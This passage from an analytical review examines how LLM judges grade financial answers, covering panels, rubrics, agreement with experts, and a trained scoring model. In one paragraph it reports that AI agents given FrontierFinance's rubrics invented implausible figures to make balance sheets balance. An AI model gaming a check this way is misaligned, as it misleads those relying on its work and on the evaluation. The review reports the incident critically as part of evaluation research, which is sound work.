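Here $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of independent judges that would provide the same amount of evidence. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine judges on general classification and found an average correlation of 0.391, which gives an $n_{\text{eff}}$ of 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise $n_{\text{eff}}$ above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The ten open models in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had a lower correlation of 0.206 and an $n_{\text{eff}}$ of about 3.5.

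A unanimous panel is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, including where benchmark builders use unanimity to select rubric criteria. Mixing families doesn't fully solve the problem. Yang and colleagues found that mixed panels also did worse than independent errors would predict. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, the median of three or four judges didn't clearly beat the best single judge on any of seven general datasets. On 83 items where the decision model Jev was confidently wrong, the median of three language models gave the same wrong answer 82 times. (Some of the reference labels for those items may themselves be wrong.)

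Financial reports show a similar pattern. In a check of 15 samples from *ICBCBench*, the judges' scores differed from one another by an average of 5.83 points out of 100, and from the experts' scores by 12.20. The experts disagreed with one another even more, so judge error doesn't explain all of the 12.20-point gap. Still, agreement among judges is weak evidence that they agree with an expert.

### Panels in two financial benchmarks

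*Beyond Knowledge to Agency* (Ding, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) introduces CNFinBench, a Chinese financial benchmark that grades open-ended answers by averaging the scores of three judges from different model families. The judges are Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3 and either GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Pro, and no model is supposed to grade its own answers.

Three financial experts graded 10% of the samples and agreed with the panel's judges, with an average kappa of 0.74. Rewording the prompts for 20% of the questions changed the scores of six candidates by an average of 3.6 points. The median rank correlation was 0.96 between wordings and 0.80 between judges. Changing the judge therefore seems to reorder the candidates more than rewording the prompt does, although the two correlations may not cover the same candidates.

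A judge that doesn't grade its own answers may still grade those of other models in its family, since the 22 candidates include several other Qwen and DeepSeek models. Varying the third judge also makes candidates' scores harder to compare. If Gemini is 3 points harsher than GPT-4o, a candidate graded by Gemini averages 1 point lower than it would have with GPT-4o for the same answers.

Ding and colleagues' choice of questions may also weaken the panel. They dropped questions that Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o all answered correctly. At least one of the usual judges therefore had trouble with each remaining question, and judges without a reference answer grade poorly when they can't answer the question themselves.

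*SECQUE* (Ben Yoash, Brief and colleagues, 2025) uses "panel" differently, to mean five calls to the same judge, GPT-4o. The benchmark has 565 expert-written questions on US company filings, such as how Nvidia's interest cover changed between 2023 and 2024. In each call, the judge compares the answer with a reference and gives it 0, 1 or 2 points. A total of 6 or more becomes a final score of 2, a total of 4 or 5 becomes 1, and anything lower becomes 0. An answer scored 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1 therefore totals 6 and counts as fully correct, though a majority vote would give it 1.

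The researchers compared several versions with expert grades on 124 answers, chosen from questions on which automated judges had disagreed.

| Method | Judge model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One call | GPT-4o | 71% |
| Majority of five calls | GPT-4o | 69% |
| Total of five calls | GPT-4o | 75% |
| Total of five calls | Llama 3.3 70B | 68% |
| Total of five calls | GPT-4o-mini | 51.5% |

Making five calls instead of one raised accuracy by 4 percentage points, or about five answers. This is probably an overestimate, because the researchers set the thresholds of 4 and 6 using the same 124 answers. The choice of model mattered much more than the number of calls. Five calls to GPT-4o-mini were far less accurate than one call to GPT-4o.

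### Whether a panel is worth its cost

A panel of Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 would cost about $73 per run at the prices in the ProfBench study, compared with $0.70 for the GPT-OSS-120B judge that the study chose. The difference would add up for a bank that grades thousands of memos a day, though both costs are small next to the 10 to 20 hours that an expert spent on each task. Paying for longer reasoning does not guarantee better judgments. In *RankJudge* (2026), which includes questions on company filings, the best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, used about 1,700 tokens per comparison, while many weaker judges used 7,000 to 10,000.

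Most banks would probably do better to spend the money on finding the single judge that agrees best with their own experts on their own subjects. A second judge from another family can then grade a sample, which should be enough to reveal strong favouritism towards one candidate. A full panel makes more sense when the bank needs to rank close competitors. In the experiment by Awuni and colleagues, changing the panel's judges altered 18.5% of pairwise outcomes compared with a panel balanced between families, so the bank should use the same judges for every candidate.

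A panel can't remove a preference that all its members share, such as liking headings or disliking very short rationales. It also can't supply information missing from the prompt. If the prompt doesn't mention that the bank has reached its lending limit for machinery exporters, three judges that approve the renewal are no more useful than one.

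## Rubrics written for each question

A rubric written for a specific question lists what a sound answer should contain and which mistakes should lose points, so it can supply facts that a general grading prompt leaves out. The judge then usually assesses each criterion separately instead of choosing a single number for the whole answer. Several financial benchmarks, including FIRE and ProfBench, grade open-ended answers against rubrics.

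### Scoring an answer against a list

Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, a benchmark of 600 finance and 500 legal questions, calculate the score of one answer as

$$s = \frac{\sum_i w_i I_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$, a whole number between −10 and 10, and $I_i$ is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. Criteria with negative weights describe faults, so an answer that meets one loses points. The score is the points earned, after deductions, divided by the points available.

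Here is an invented rubric for the exporter's credit line, assuming the file shows that the large buyer can cancel its contract in June.

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Recommends a decision, with a limit and a term | +5 |
| States that earnings cover the interest bill | +5 |
| States that one buyer accounts for 40% of sales | +6 |
| Proposes a way to limit the loss if that buyer fails or leaves | +8 |
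| States that the buyer can cancel in June | +6 |
| Gives a figure or fact that contradicts the accounts | −8 |

The 60-word answer recommends a twelve-month renewal at the same limit with credit insurance, and mentions the interest cover. It earns 18 of 30 points, or 60%. The padded 400-word answer also gets 60%, because company history and headings earn no points. The 400-word answer that adds a warning about June gets 80%. An answer that recommends renewal because the company supposedly has no debt earns 5 points and loses 8, for a score of −10%.

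### Errors that a rubric reduces and errors that it moves

A rubric like this gives the judge fewer opportunities to reward padding or a confident tone. It also limits the effect of unstable verdicts, since a verdict that changes between runs affects only the points for that criterion. In *FinResearchBench II* (Luan, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a judge marked 6,625 criteria three times each and gave the same verdict every time on 91% of them. On average, two runs therefore disagreed on about 6% of the criteria. If verdicts changed independently across criteria, a score based on 25 equally weighted criteria would have a standard deviation of about 3.5 points out of 100 between runs.

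A judge's marks on different criteria may not be independent. A judge that rates a report highly overall could decide many borderline criteria in its favor. Luan and colleagues put the whole list, often more than 100 criteria, in one prompt. PRBench's judge marks each criterion separately, which should weaken this effect.

The rubric's author now makes some of the decisions that the judge used to make. Suppose a new answer gives a clear decision and mentions the interest cover, the 40% share and the June cancellation, but proposes no protection. It earns 22 points and beats the 60-word answer's 18, though it leaves the bank exposed to the risk it describes. If the author raises the weight for protection from 8 to 14, the 60-word answer leads by 24 to 22, with no change in the judge's verdicts. The rubric can also omit something important. If the bank has reached its lending limit for machinery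 exporters, this rubric still gives 60% to an answer recommending a renewal that the bank can't make.

Even writing a criterion as a reward instead of a deduction changes the score. If the last criterion became "gives no figure or fact that contradicts the accounts: +8", the 60-word answer would rise from 18/30 (60%) to 26/38 (68%). When Akyürek and colleagues compare categories of criteria, they avoid this by measuring from the lowest possible score instead of from zero, which gives 68% with either wording.

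One mistake can also lose points under several criteria. *BIGFINANCEBENCH* (Wang, Meinhardt and colleagues, 2026) includes a question about subscription revenue at the online-learning company Udemy. One criterion gives 3 points for finding that the company retains 97% of revenue from large customers. An AI agent that misread this as 95% but did everything else correctly would also get the retained revenue, the new total, the increase and the final percentage wrong, losing 24 of the 30 points in the printed rubric. This may be fair if the reader needs the final figure, but the nine criteria clearly aren't independent.

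As a rule of thumb, the criteria for that benchmark's 928 questions include a step only if at least 95 of 100 finance experts would expect it in any perfect answer, regardless of method. The rule is practical there because the benchmark accepts only questions with one agreed answer. For the exporter, lenders might not reach 95% agreement on much beyond the arithmetic.

Separate experts reviewed PRBench's criteria and accepted 93.9% of them. At that rate, a finance question with the median of 16 criteria has about one that a second expert would reject. The review also does little to detect criteria that the rubric's writer forgot.

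### The same judge with and without a rubric

Each of the 25 tasks in *FrontierFinance*, published in April 2026, requires a complete financial model in a spreadsheet. In one task, an investment firm is considering a leveraged buyout (a purchase funded largely with debt) of the games company Electronic Arts. People took 18.3 hours per task on average. None of the figures here come from another benchmark of the same name, which has 220 questions and three judges that vote.

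The rubrics contain up to 140 scoring criteria, some of which give partial credit. For example, the buyout rubric awards 50 points if the model uses only permitted sources and labels them all clearly, but only 20 if one label is imprecise. A model built on the wrong filing or fiscal year fails before scoring starts.

Without these rubrics, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave each spreadsheet a single score from 0 to 100 based on a short general guideline, and its scores had a correlation of 0.204 with human grades. The correlation rose to 0.627 when it used the rubrics and worked through the criteria one category at a time.

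The improvement is large, but the experiment can't show how much of it came from splitting the grade into criteria. Someone without financial expertise wrote the general guideline, so the rubrics also gave the judge expert knowledge it had lacked. In a fairer comparison, a finance professional would write a page of general guidance and the judge would give one score. The human graders also used the rubrics. As with the reference answers in the experiment by Krumdick and colleagues, giving the judge the graders' standard should bring its scores closer to theirs, even if some of the criteria are poor.

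The sample was also small. People graded 20 spreadsheets that two AI models built for ten tasks. If the correlations come from those 20, their 95% confidence intervals are about −0.26 to 0.59 without the rubric and 0.26 to 0.84 with it.

Even with the rubric, the judge scored answers too high. Across all 25 tasks, it gave GPT-5.4 an average of 87.5% and Claude Opus 4.6 an average of 83.0%. On the ten tasks that people graded, the human averages were 70.9% and 61.8%. Different tasks may explain part of the gap, but the paper also reports that the judge consistently scored higher than the human graders. A firm with a pass mark of 80% would pass both models on the judge's averages, though both fell below that mark on the human ones.

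### How closely experts agree with one another

A correlation of 0.627 is much lower than among the human graders in FrontierFinance, whose scores had a correlation of 0.986 with one another and 0.965 with the lead expert's. These graders were trained data annotators working under one finance analyst, and analysts from different firms would probably agree less.

Four other benchmarks compare judges with people who graded the same material:

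- For PRBench, two experts and several judges marked whether answers to 101 questions met each criterion. The benchmark uses o4-mini, which agreed with the experts about as well as GPT-4.1 did (kappa 0.605) and better than Claude Haiku 4.5 (0.535).
- In FinResearchBench II, three financial analysts with about ten years' experience each checked reports against criteria, as did GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. There were 4,052 combinations of a report and a criterion.
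- *ICBCBench* has 40 report-writing tasks, and most of its rubrics have 12 to 16 detailed parts. Experts scored reports from five research agents on questions in their own fields.
- *FinTrace* applies the same nine measures to every question instead of writing a new rubric. A program calculates three of them, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores the other six from 1 to 5. Six people, working in pairs, scored 90 records of agents' work, 30 for each of three measures.

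| Source | What the graders judged | Agreement between people | Agreement between judge and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akyürek and colleagues | Whether an answer meets a criterion | 0.589 | 0.603 |
| Luan and colleagues | Whether a report meets a criterion | 0.622 | 0.694 |
| *ICBCBench* | Ranking of reports | 0.638 | 0.643 |
| *FinTrace* | Relevance of each step | 0.709 | 0.631 |
| *FinTrace* | Logical order of the steps | 0.979 | 0.857 |
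| *FinTrace* | Quality of the final answer | 0.567 | 0.720 |

The first two rows use Cohen's kappa and the third uses Spearman's correlation. FinTrace uses Krippendorff's alpha for agreement between people and a weighted kappa for the judge, so even the two figures in its rows aren't strictly comparable.

FinTrace's judge appears to agree with people on final answers better than they agree with each other. This is possible because the study compared the judge with the average of two people, which cancels some of their individual harshness or leniency. If every pair of graders, including the judge, had a correlation of $r$, the judge's correlation with the average of two people would be

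$$\frac{r}{\sqrt{(1+r)/2}}$$

For $r = 0.567$, this is 0.64. If we treat FinTrace's figures as ordinary correlations, averaging could explain about half of the gap between 0.567 and 0.720.

The human raters in FinTrace agreed least on final answer quality, a single score that combines accuracy, completeness and clarity. They agreed much more on whether the steps followed a logical order. This somewhat supports splitting a broad grade into narrower ones, though each agreement figure is based on only 30 records.

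ICBCBench's figures exclude samples with poor consensus among the experts, which left 36 samples on 15 questions. Even in these, two experts' scores for the same report differed by an average of 15.36 points out of 100. Both the experts and the judges would probably have agreed less on the excluded samples.

BigFinanceBench reports much higher kappas, from 0.952 to 0.973, but these measure agreement between two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.7. They also cover only whether the final answer was correct, which is easy to check against a reference. On rubric points, the Claude judge gave GPT-5.5 an average of 5.3 percentage points more than the Gemini judge did, enough to move it from third place to first. Wang and colleagues checked samples of the grading by hand but don't report a figure for agreement with experts.

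### What matching the experts means

PRBench's kappas of 0.603 and 0.589 suggest that o4-mini could replace one of two expert graders without making the verdicts less consistent. But a judge can match this level of agreement and still make mistakes that both experts would notice.

Suppose two experts mark 100 criteria and agree on 80 of them, and the judge also agrees with each expert on 80. On the 20 disputed criteria, the judge's mark must match one expert's or the other's, so it agrees with each on 10 on average. The other 70 agreements must come from the 80 undisputed criteria, so the judge contradicts both experts on the remaining 10. In general, if the experts agree on a share $a$ of the criteria and the judge agrees with each expert at that same rate, it contradicts both on a share of $(1-a)/2$.

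These numbers may be close to PRBench's. If the answers met about half of the criteria, a kappa of 0.59 would correspond to roughly 80% agreement. A third expert with the same agreement would also contradict the other two on 10 criteria, so the judge is no worse than a typical expert in this respect, though it is worse than a panel of experts who discuss their disagreements. Its errors could also all favour one candidate model, and an average kappa would not show this.

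The experts and the judge use the same rubric, so their agreement on the verdicts also doesn't show that the rubric is good. They would agree almost perfectly if the only criterion were whether the answer names the exporter.

Rubrics can impose a single standard where competent people disagree, which is a serious problem for a public benchmark. The problem is smaller for a bank, which can settle some of these disagreements through its own policy. If its credit committee requires insurance whenever one buyer exceeds 30% of sales, the rubric can include that rule, even if other lenders would accept a smaller credit line instead. Where the policy leaves a question open, the rubric should accept any reasonable solution.

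### Keeping only the criteria on which judges agree

Luan and colleagues tried to remove disputed criteria automatically. They took 104 questions from users of a financial research service, collected ten reports on each, and had language models turn the reports into 14,450 possible criteria. Their three judges checked each criterion against all ten reports for its question. The researchers kept a criterion only if all three judges agreed on every report, which left 3,687. They then removed criteria that all ten reports met or all ten failed, leaving 2,600, or 18% of the original list.

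The check against human analysts supports using unanimous verdicts. In the 2,867 cases where the three judges were unanimous and the three analysts were too, the two groups gave the same verdict 98.7% of the time. In another 569 cases, the judges were unanimous but the analysts were split, so the filter also keeps some criteria that experts would dispute.

Requiring the judges to be unanimous also discards many clear criteria. When the judges disagreed, the analysts were still unanimous 40% of the time. A criterion must get unanimous verdicts on ten reports in a row, so a single borderline report can eliminate a good one. The judges were unanimous in 84.8% of the cases in the check, and if each report had that chance independently, only 19% of criteria would survive all ten.

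The filter probably removes criteria that require interpretation more often than others. When one judge repeated its grading, at least one verdict changed for 10.0% of criteria about insight and 6.9% of those about following instructions. In the exporter example, the criterion "states that one buyer accounts for 40% of sales" would probably pass, but "explains why this dependence makes a twelve-month renewal risky" might not, though it is closer to what a credit officer needs to know.

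The largest gap in the rubrics is risks that every report misses. The criteria come from the reports, so a risk that none of them mentions is unlikely to become a criterion. If it did, the second filter would remove it because all ten reports would fail it. Of the 1,087 criteria that this filter removed, all ten reports met 1,056 and all ten failed the other 31.

These gaps matter less if the aim is only to rank existing products. Leaving out any one judge produced a ranking that correlated at 0.988 with the original, and dropping the second filter didn't change the order. But the analysts only checked whether reports met the criteria, not how important each criterion was, and every surviving criterion counts equally. A high score therefore means that a report covers many points the judges can check consistently, but not necessarily that it gives good financial advice.

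### When a rubric rewards coverage over judgment

A PRBench question asks how a bank can get through a market shock without forced asset sales while keeping its liquidity coverage ratio above the legal minimum. This ratio compares a bank's easily sold assets with the cash it could lose in 30 days. The rubric gives 10 points for giving at least three numerical warning signs and another 10 for naming all four steps on a list. A treasurer who picked the two most useful warning signs and explained three of the steps well would earn none of those 20 points.

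Candidates that can see the rubric may also meet its literal requirements in ways that defeat its purpose. In FrontierFinance, the AI agents received the rubrics along with the tasks. Human graders found that the agents often invented implausible values to meet the requirement that the balance sheet balance.

On ICBCBench, Grok-3 DeepSearch answered only 10% of the English factual questions correctly but scored 56.4 out of 100 on its English reports. Some gap is reasonable because the reports covered different questions and tested different skills, but the report score alone would give a reader little idea of how unreliable the system was with facts.

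In PRBench, as in Lin's examination data, longer answers did not always score higher. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B wrote nearly twice as much as the best-scoring models.

Better criteria can solve part of the problem. The exporter rubric could deduct 10 points for recommending renewal without protection against the loss of the large buyer. The answer that described this risk but proposed no protection would then fall from 22 points to 12, below the score of the 60-word answer. A bank can also keep the rubric hidden from the candidates.

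It also helps to report final-answer accuracy separately from the rubric score. In BigFinanceBench, Gemini 3 Flash had a higher rubric score than Gemini 3.1 Pro (43.0% versus 40.7%), but Pro gave the correct final answer more often (34.9% versus 26.2%). Pro is therefore the better choice for a firm that checks only the final number, though a firm that needs a derivation it can audit might prefer Flash.

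### Rubrics compared with direct preference

The most serious challenge to rubrics comes from a study of legal work, *JUDGMENTBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Practising lawyers graded documents for 30 realistic legal tasks, both with rubrics and by choosing the better of two documents. For each task, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote documents at three intended levels of quality, using different prompts. The lawyers gave 1,539 rubric scores and made 1,530 pairwise choices.

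The pairwise choices matched the intended order far better than the rubric scores did, with an average rank correlation of 0.908 compared with 0.150, and took less than half the time. LLM judges showed the same pattern. This may be because experienced lawyers recognise qualities, such as persuasiveness, that are hard to write down as criteria. A good credit memo also has some of these qualities.

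Individual pairwise choices matched the intended order only 66.9% of the time, compared with 54.2% for the rubrics. The high correlation of 0.908 comes from combining about 51 choices per task, and few banks would collect that many for one loan.

The result also depends on how the researchers created the three levels. A lawyer with more than 30 years' experience found the differences realistic, but they came from prompts rather than known legal errors. The rubrics date from 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6 may have met most of their criteria even at the lowest level, which would leave little room for the scores to differ. In that case, the experiment shows that these rubrics had become too easy, and newer ones might distinguish the levels better.

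Pairwise grading also doesn't show whether either answer is good enough. A bank choosing between two candidate models could reasonably rely on pairwise comparisons by its own credit officers. But to approve a single memo, it needs stated requirements, because a memo can be better than another and still leave out the June cancellation.

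## A scoring model trained for financial answers

A general-purpose judge may apply a good rubric more strictly or more leniently than experts do. Training the judge on answers that experts have scored could correct this. Zhang and colleagues trained such a judge to score answers to the 2,000 open-ended business questions in the FIRE benchmark. Du Xiaoman, a Chinese internet finance company, built FIRE with the finance schools of Tsinghua and Renmin universities and published it in February 2026.

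### The complaint about ordinary judges

Zhang and colleagues say that ordinary judges score equivalent answers inconsistently because they are sensitive to answer length, prompt wording and their own biases. Their source for this is *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), a survey with no experiments of its own.

The survey supports the complaints about length and about individual judges. It describes a preference for longer, authoritative-looking and well-formatted answers as common to all judges, and a preference for their own answers as specific to the individual judge. The claim about length is too strong, since padding tests found no clear preference for longer answers in GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4. The survey's section on bias covers text inserted to manipulate a judge but not ordinary rewording of the grading prompt. JudgeSense and the Upwork study are better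 evidence that rewording matters, because both also repeated the unchanged prompt.

Zhang and colleagues' complaint that ordinary judges' scores vary is plausible. But they did not measure how much the scores vary on FIRE's own questions, so the size of the problem they set out to fix is unknown.

### From draft rubric to tested rubric

Each question has its own rubric, which describes what an answer must contain to earn each score from 1 to 5. The researchers produced the rubrics in four steps:

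1. Several language models each draft a rubric, covering the information an answer needs, the reasoning that should connect it and any business constraints.
2. One model merges the drafts.
3. Financial experts correct mistakes and add rules that practitioners know but rarely write down.
4. Annotators use the rubric to score sample answers from language models. If they can't score an answer, or their scores differ widely, the rubric is revised.

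For the exporter's credit line, an answer might score 5 only if it includes a decision with a limit and a term, the interest cover, and protection against losing the large buyer. A sound decision that overlooks the buyer might score 3, and a recommendation based on false figures might score 1.

The trial in step 4 would probably expose a gap in this rubric. An answer that proposes credit insurance but gives no term fits neither the description of a 5 nor that of a 3, so annotators would give it different scores until someone added a rule for it. Luan and colleagues deleted criteria their judges disagreed on, whereas here the experts can keep a difficult requirement and word it more clearly. But the paper doesn't report how closely annotators agreed before or after the revisions, so it's hard to tell how much the trial helped.

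### Training on scores and reasons

The scoring model started as Qwen3-32B, an open general-purpose model. To make training material, the researchers rewrote and generalised the benchmark's questions and rubrics. Annotators then scored answers and explained each score in about one sentence, such as "3: sensible renewal, but ignores the dependence on one buyer".

Most of the human scores were 3, 4 or 5. A model trained only on these would have few examples of bad answers and might rarely give a 1 or 2. The researchers therefore had several models write more answers and several large models score them by vote. They used the answers on which the large models mostly agreed to fill the underrepresented scores.

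As a result, many of the low scores probably come from ordinary judges, which the researchers considered unstable. Selecting for agreement keeps errors that the voters share and favours answers that are obviously bad. A recommendation about an exporter that reads well but includes an invented debt-free balance sheet might split the vote and be excluded, even though a bank most needs its judge to reject answers like this.

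The first of two training stages was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce worked examples. The researchers expanded each annotator's short reason into a longer chain of reasoning that ended in the annotator's score, and trained Qwen3-32B to write both the reasoning and the score. Because these explanations were written to fit a known score, they teach the model to justify a grade, but the explanations it later writes may not reflect how it reached its own scores.

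The second stage was reinforcement learning. The model scores an answer, a program computes a reward, and training makes high-reward outputs more likely. One part of the reward depends on the format, so that another program can read the score. The other part increases as the score gets closer to the human one. The paper doesn't give the formula, but a simple version would be

$$r = 1 - \frac{|\hat{s} - s|}{4}$$

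where $\hat{s}$ is the model's score and $s$ is the human score. If the annotator gave the exporter answer a 3, the model would earn 1 for a 3, 0.75 for a 4 and 0.5 for a 5.

The researchers also removed a length penalty from the training method. That penalty normally discourages a model from writing too much itself, so removing it does not directly affect whether the judge favours long answers.

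### How large an error of 0.755 is

The test had 330 answers, and the measure was the mean absolute error, here the average distance between the judge's score and the annotators'.

| Judge | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| FIRE's scoring model | 0.755 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.814 |
| Qwen3-235B (thinking version) | 0.824 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.867 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 0.887 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.906 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.929 |
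| Qwen3 Max | 0.944 |
| GLM 4.6 | 0.947 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1.042 |

The model with the lowest error has only 32 billion parameters, a size that a firm can run on its own servers. But 0.755 is still a large error on a scale where the worst possible error is 4. For example, a judge would have an error of 0.75 if, out of 100 answers, it scored 43 correctly, missed 41 by one point, 14 by two and 2 by three. If a bank required memos to score a 4, such a judge would often pass or fail the wrong ones.

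How good an error of 0.755 is also depends on how the human scores were distributed. If they were spread evenly over 3, 4 and 5, giving every answer a 4 would produce an error of only 0.667, lower than any of the ten judges'. If they were spread evenly from 1 to 5, the best constant score would be 3, with an error of 1.2, and the scoring model would be clearly useful. The annotators' training scores were mostly between 3 and 5, but the paper doesn't give the distribution for the test. Reporting the test error of the best constant score would show whether the scoring model does better.

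Training on closeness can also pull scores towards the middle. Suppose a judge estimates a 40% chance that annotators would give an answer a 2, a 25% chance of a 3 and a 35% chance of a 5. Under the simple reward above, its best choice is a 3, with an expected error of 1.1 points, compared with 1.3 for a 2. That lowers the average error, but it makes good and bad answers harder to tell apart. A rank correlation with the human scores, which the paper doesn't report, would help show whether this happened.

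### Whether training explains the lead

The scoring model's lead over Gemini 3 Pro is 0.059 points per answer, or about 20 points across the 330 answers. The paper gives no margin of error. If the difference between the two judges' errors had a standard deviation of 0.8 points across answers, the 95% margin would be about 0.09, so the lead could be due to chance. The 0.112-point lead over GPT-5.1 would exceed that margin.

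The paper labels its test set "330@mean4" but doesn't define the label. It may mean that the researchers averaged each judge's results over four runs. If so, they already have the data to show how much each judge's scores vary between runs.

The most important missing comparison is with Qwen3-32B before training, which would show how much of the result comes from the training and how much from the base model. The paper also doesn't compare any judge's error with and without the question-specific rubrics, so the table doesn't show how much the rubrics helped.

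The scoring model had another advantage because it had learned from the project's annotators how high to score. If Gemini ranked the answers well but scored them all half a point too low, adding half a point to each score could remove much of its error. A fair comparison would give every judge some of the annotators' scores to calibrate against.

Several annotators agreed exactly on the score for each of the 330 answers. This makes the human scores more trustworthy, but it leaves out disputed answers, where a judge's errors would probably be larger. Even on these clear cases, the best judge was off by three-quarters of a point on average.

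### New questions and stronger candidates

FIRE's scoring model was trained on rewritten versions of the benchmark's own questions. That is reasonable for a judge that will only grade answers to FIRE's questions, but the result may not carry over to a bank's own questions.

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, tested this problem outside finance. They trained three open models to judge which of two answers to a mathematics or general knowledge question was correct. All the judges did worse on questions they had not seen in training.

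They also trained judges on answers from older, weaker models and tested them on answers from newer, stronger ones. On the mathematics questions, accuracy fell for every judge and training method. Stronger models' mistakes may be harder to spot. Judges trained on the newer answers did fairly well on older ones. Retraining on the newer answers also improved accuracy on them, so part of the loss came from outdated training data, and a trained judge will probably need new human scores as the models it grades improve.

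A trained judge can also depend on the prompt it was trained with. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (2024) found that judges trained on one task with a fixed template became narrow classifiers that did poorly elsewhere. FIRE's separate rubrics give its judge more variety, but it is an open question whether rewording a rubric would change its scores.

### The developer's own model in first place

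Du Xiaoman's financial model, XuanYuan 4.0, has the highest overall average on FIRE's 3,000 business questions, at 79.08%, ahead of GPT-5.2 at 77.46%. Du Xiaoman also helped build both the test and the judge.

Ordinary self-preference is an unlikely explanation, because XuanYuan 4.0 and the scoring model have different base models, Seed-OSS-36B and Qwen3-32B. Shared standards are a more plausible concern, because Du Xiaoman trained XuanYuan 4.0 partly on scenarios from its own business. If similar ideas of a good answer also shaped the rubrics and the human scores, XuanYuan's answers would fit them well. That might suit Du Xiaoman's own purposes, but another lender might have different standards.

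A small bias in the judge's scores would be enough to create the lead. If XuanYuan 4.0 and GPT-5.2 did equally well on the 1,000 questions with reference answers, the whole 1.62-percentage-point gap would come from the other 2,000, where it would be 2.43 percentage points. If a score of 5 counts as 100% and a score of 4 as 80%, that is about 0.12 points on the five-point scale, far less than the judge's average error of 0.755. Random errors would mostly cancel out over 2,000 questions, but a consistent bias of 0.12 points towards one model would remain.

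The paper doesn't give separate results for the open-ended questions. It also doesn't compare the scoring model's grades with human grades separately for each candidate, as ProfBench did for its judges. Without that comparison, the order of the top two models is not well established.

### Other trained judges tested on financial answers

Researchers have tested several other trained judges in finance, but mostly on checking whether an answer agrees with a document. This is easier than grading a credit recommendation, because the document determines the correct verdict.

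*Atla Selene Mini* (2025), which describes a general judge based on Llama 3.1 8B, comes closest to a before-and-after test. On FinanceBench, a set of questions about company filings, the judge's accuracy against expert labels was 71.7%, compared with 66.4% for Llama 3.1 8B without the judge training, using the same prompt. The trained model also kept its advantage when the prompt format was varied on a general benchmark. This is closer to a stability test than anything in FIRE, but individual verdicts can change even when overall accuracy stays steady.

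The gain over a prompted model was larger in *FRED* (Tan, Huang and Wu, 2025), which trained Phi-4 to find errors planted in answers about financial reports, such as a wrong date or amount. The trained model scored 97.5 out of 100 on F1, a measure that combines missed errors and false alarms, compared with 90.3 for OpenAI's o3. The test errors came from the same kind of process as the training errors, so the trained model had already seen similar ones. Mistakes that candidate models make naturally may be harder to find.

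Prompted models did better than trained ones in two other comparisons. *FinReflectKG* (Kumar, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested judges on 755 answers about American companies' annual reports. The trained judge Lynx-8B had an F1 score of 0.831, behind two much larger prompted models, GPT-OSS-120B at 0.849 and Qwen3-235B at 0.863. These scores look similar because 68% of the answers were correct, so a program that marked every answer correct would get 0.809. On the Matthews correlation, where such a program would get 0, Lynx had 0.374 and the other two had 0.493 and 0.505.

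In *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG*, Sardana (2025) likewise found that, on two sets of financial questions, GPT-4o-mini with a simple grading prompt caught wrong answers better than specially trained judges. A commercial product from Cleanlab, which hosts the study's code, also beat the trained judges.

None of these judges grades open-ended advice. *Fin-PRM* (2025) trains a model to score the steps of financial reasoning, but its training signal is based partly on how often a step leads to the known correct answer, and the question about the exporter's loan has no such answer.

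### How training can teach a judge the wrong cue

Training can create a length bias if the correct and incorrect answers differ in length. In *PHANTOM*, Ji, Seyler and colleagues (2025) built a set of correct and incorrect answers about long financial documents and suggested training open models on it to detect errors. In *Beyond Binary Detection*, Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026) later found that the incorrect answers in this set averaged 76.5 words and the correct ones 35.0.

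Every incorrect answer had at least 28 words, while at least half of the correct ones had 25 or fewer. A program that rejected every answer of 28 words or more would therefore be right at least 75% of the time without reading a document. A model trained on these pairs could learn the same rule, and it would then reject the 400-word exporter answer that warns about the June cancellation.

*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) shows how badly such a shortcut can fail. The researchers trained judges to find the step at which an AI agent's work went wrong, and the judges scored between 99.7% and 100%. Adding text that moved a cue in the records lowered their scores by 31 to 99 percentage points. The same change lowered the score of Qwen3-8B, a smaller relative of FIRE's base model, by 4.5 points before training and by more than 30 after it.

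FIRE's extra low-scoring answers could contain a similar cue. If they tended to be short, the scoring model may have learned that short answers deserve low scores. Publishing the average length of the training answers at each score would give readers a simple first check.

### An experiment to test the claim of stability

The claim that FIRE's scoring model is more stable than ordinary judges needs a direct test. Researchers could take 200 answers to questions that played no part in training and prepare several versions of each:

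- a version with 200 words of padding and no new substance
- a shorter version that keeps every relevant point
- a version with the same words under headings and bullet points
- the original answer with a reworded rubric
- a version with a serious error, such as a false debt figure

Experts would confirm that only the last version deserves a different score. Qwen3-32B would then grade everything before and after training, using both the question's rubric and a general grading prompt. Gemini 3 Pro would do the same. Each judge would also grade the unchanged answers several times to measure how much its scores vary at random.

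If rubrics make scores stable, padding and rewording answers should change the untrained Qwen3-32B's scores less with the rubric than with the general prompt. If training helps further, the changes should be smaller still with the trained model. With 200 answers and a standard deviation of 0.8 points in the score changes, the test could measure an average change to within about 0.11 points.

Using one scoring model for every candidate keeps the standard the same, but another model trained in the same way might rank the candidates differently. A separate test of this would be to train a second scoring model from a different base, using scores from other annotators, and compare how the two rank the 14 models in FIRE's results.

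The version with the false debt figure matters as much as the others, because a judge that gave every answer a 4 would show no effect of length, formatting or wording, but would also give a 4 to a loan recommendation based on invented accounts.

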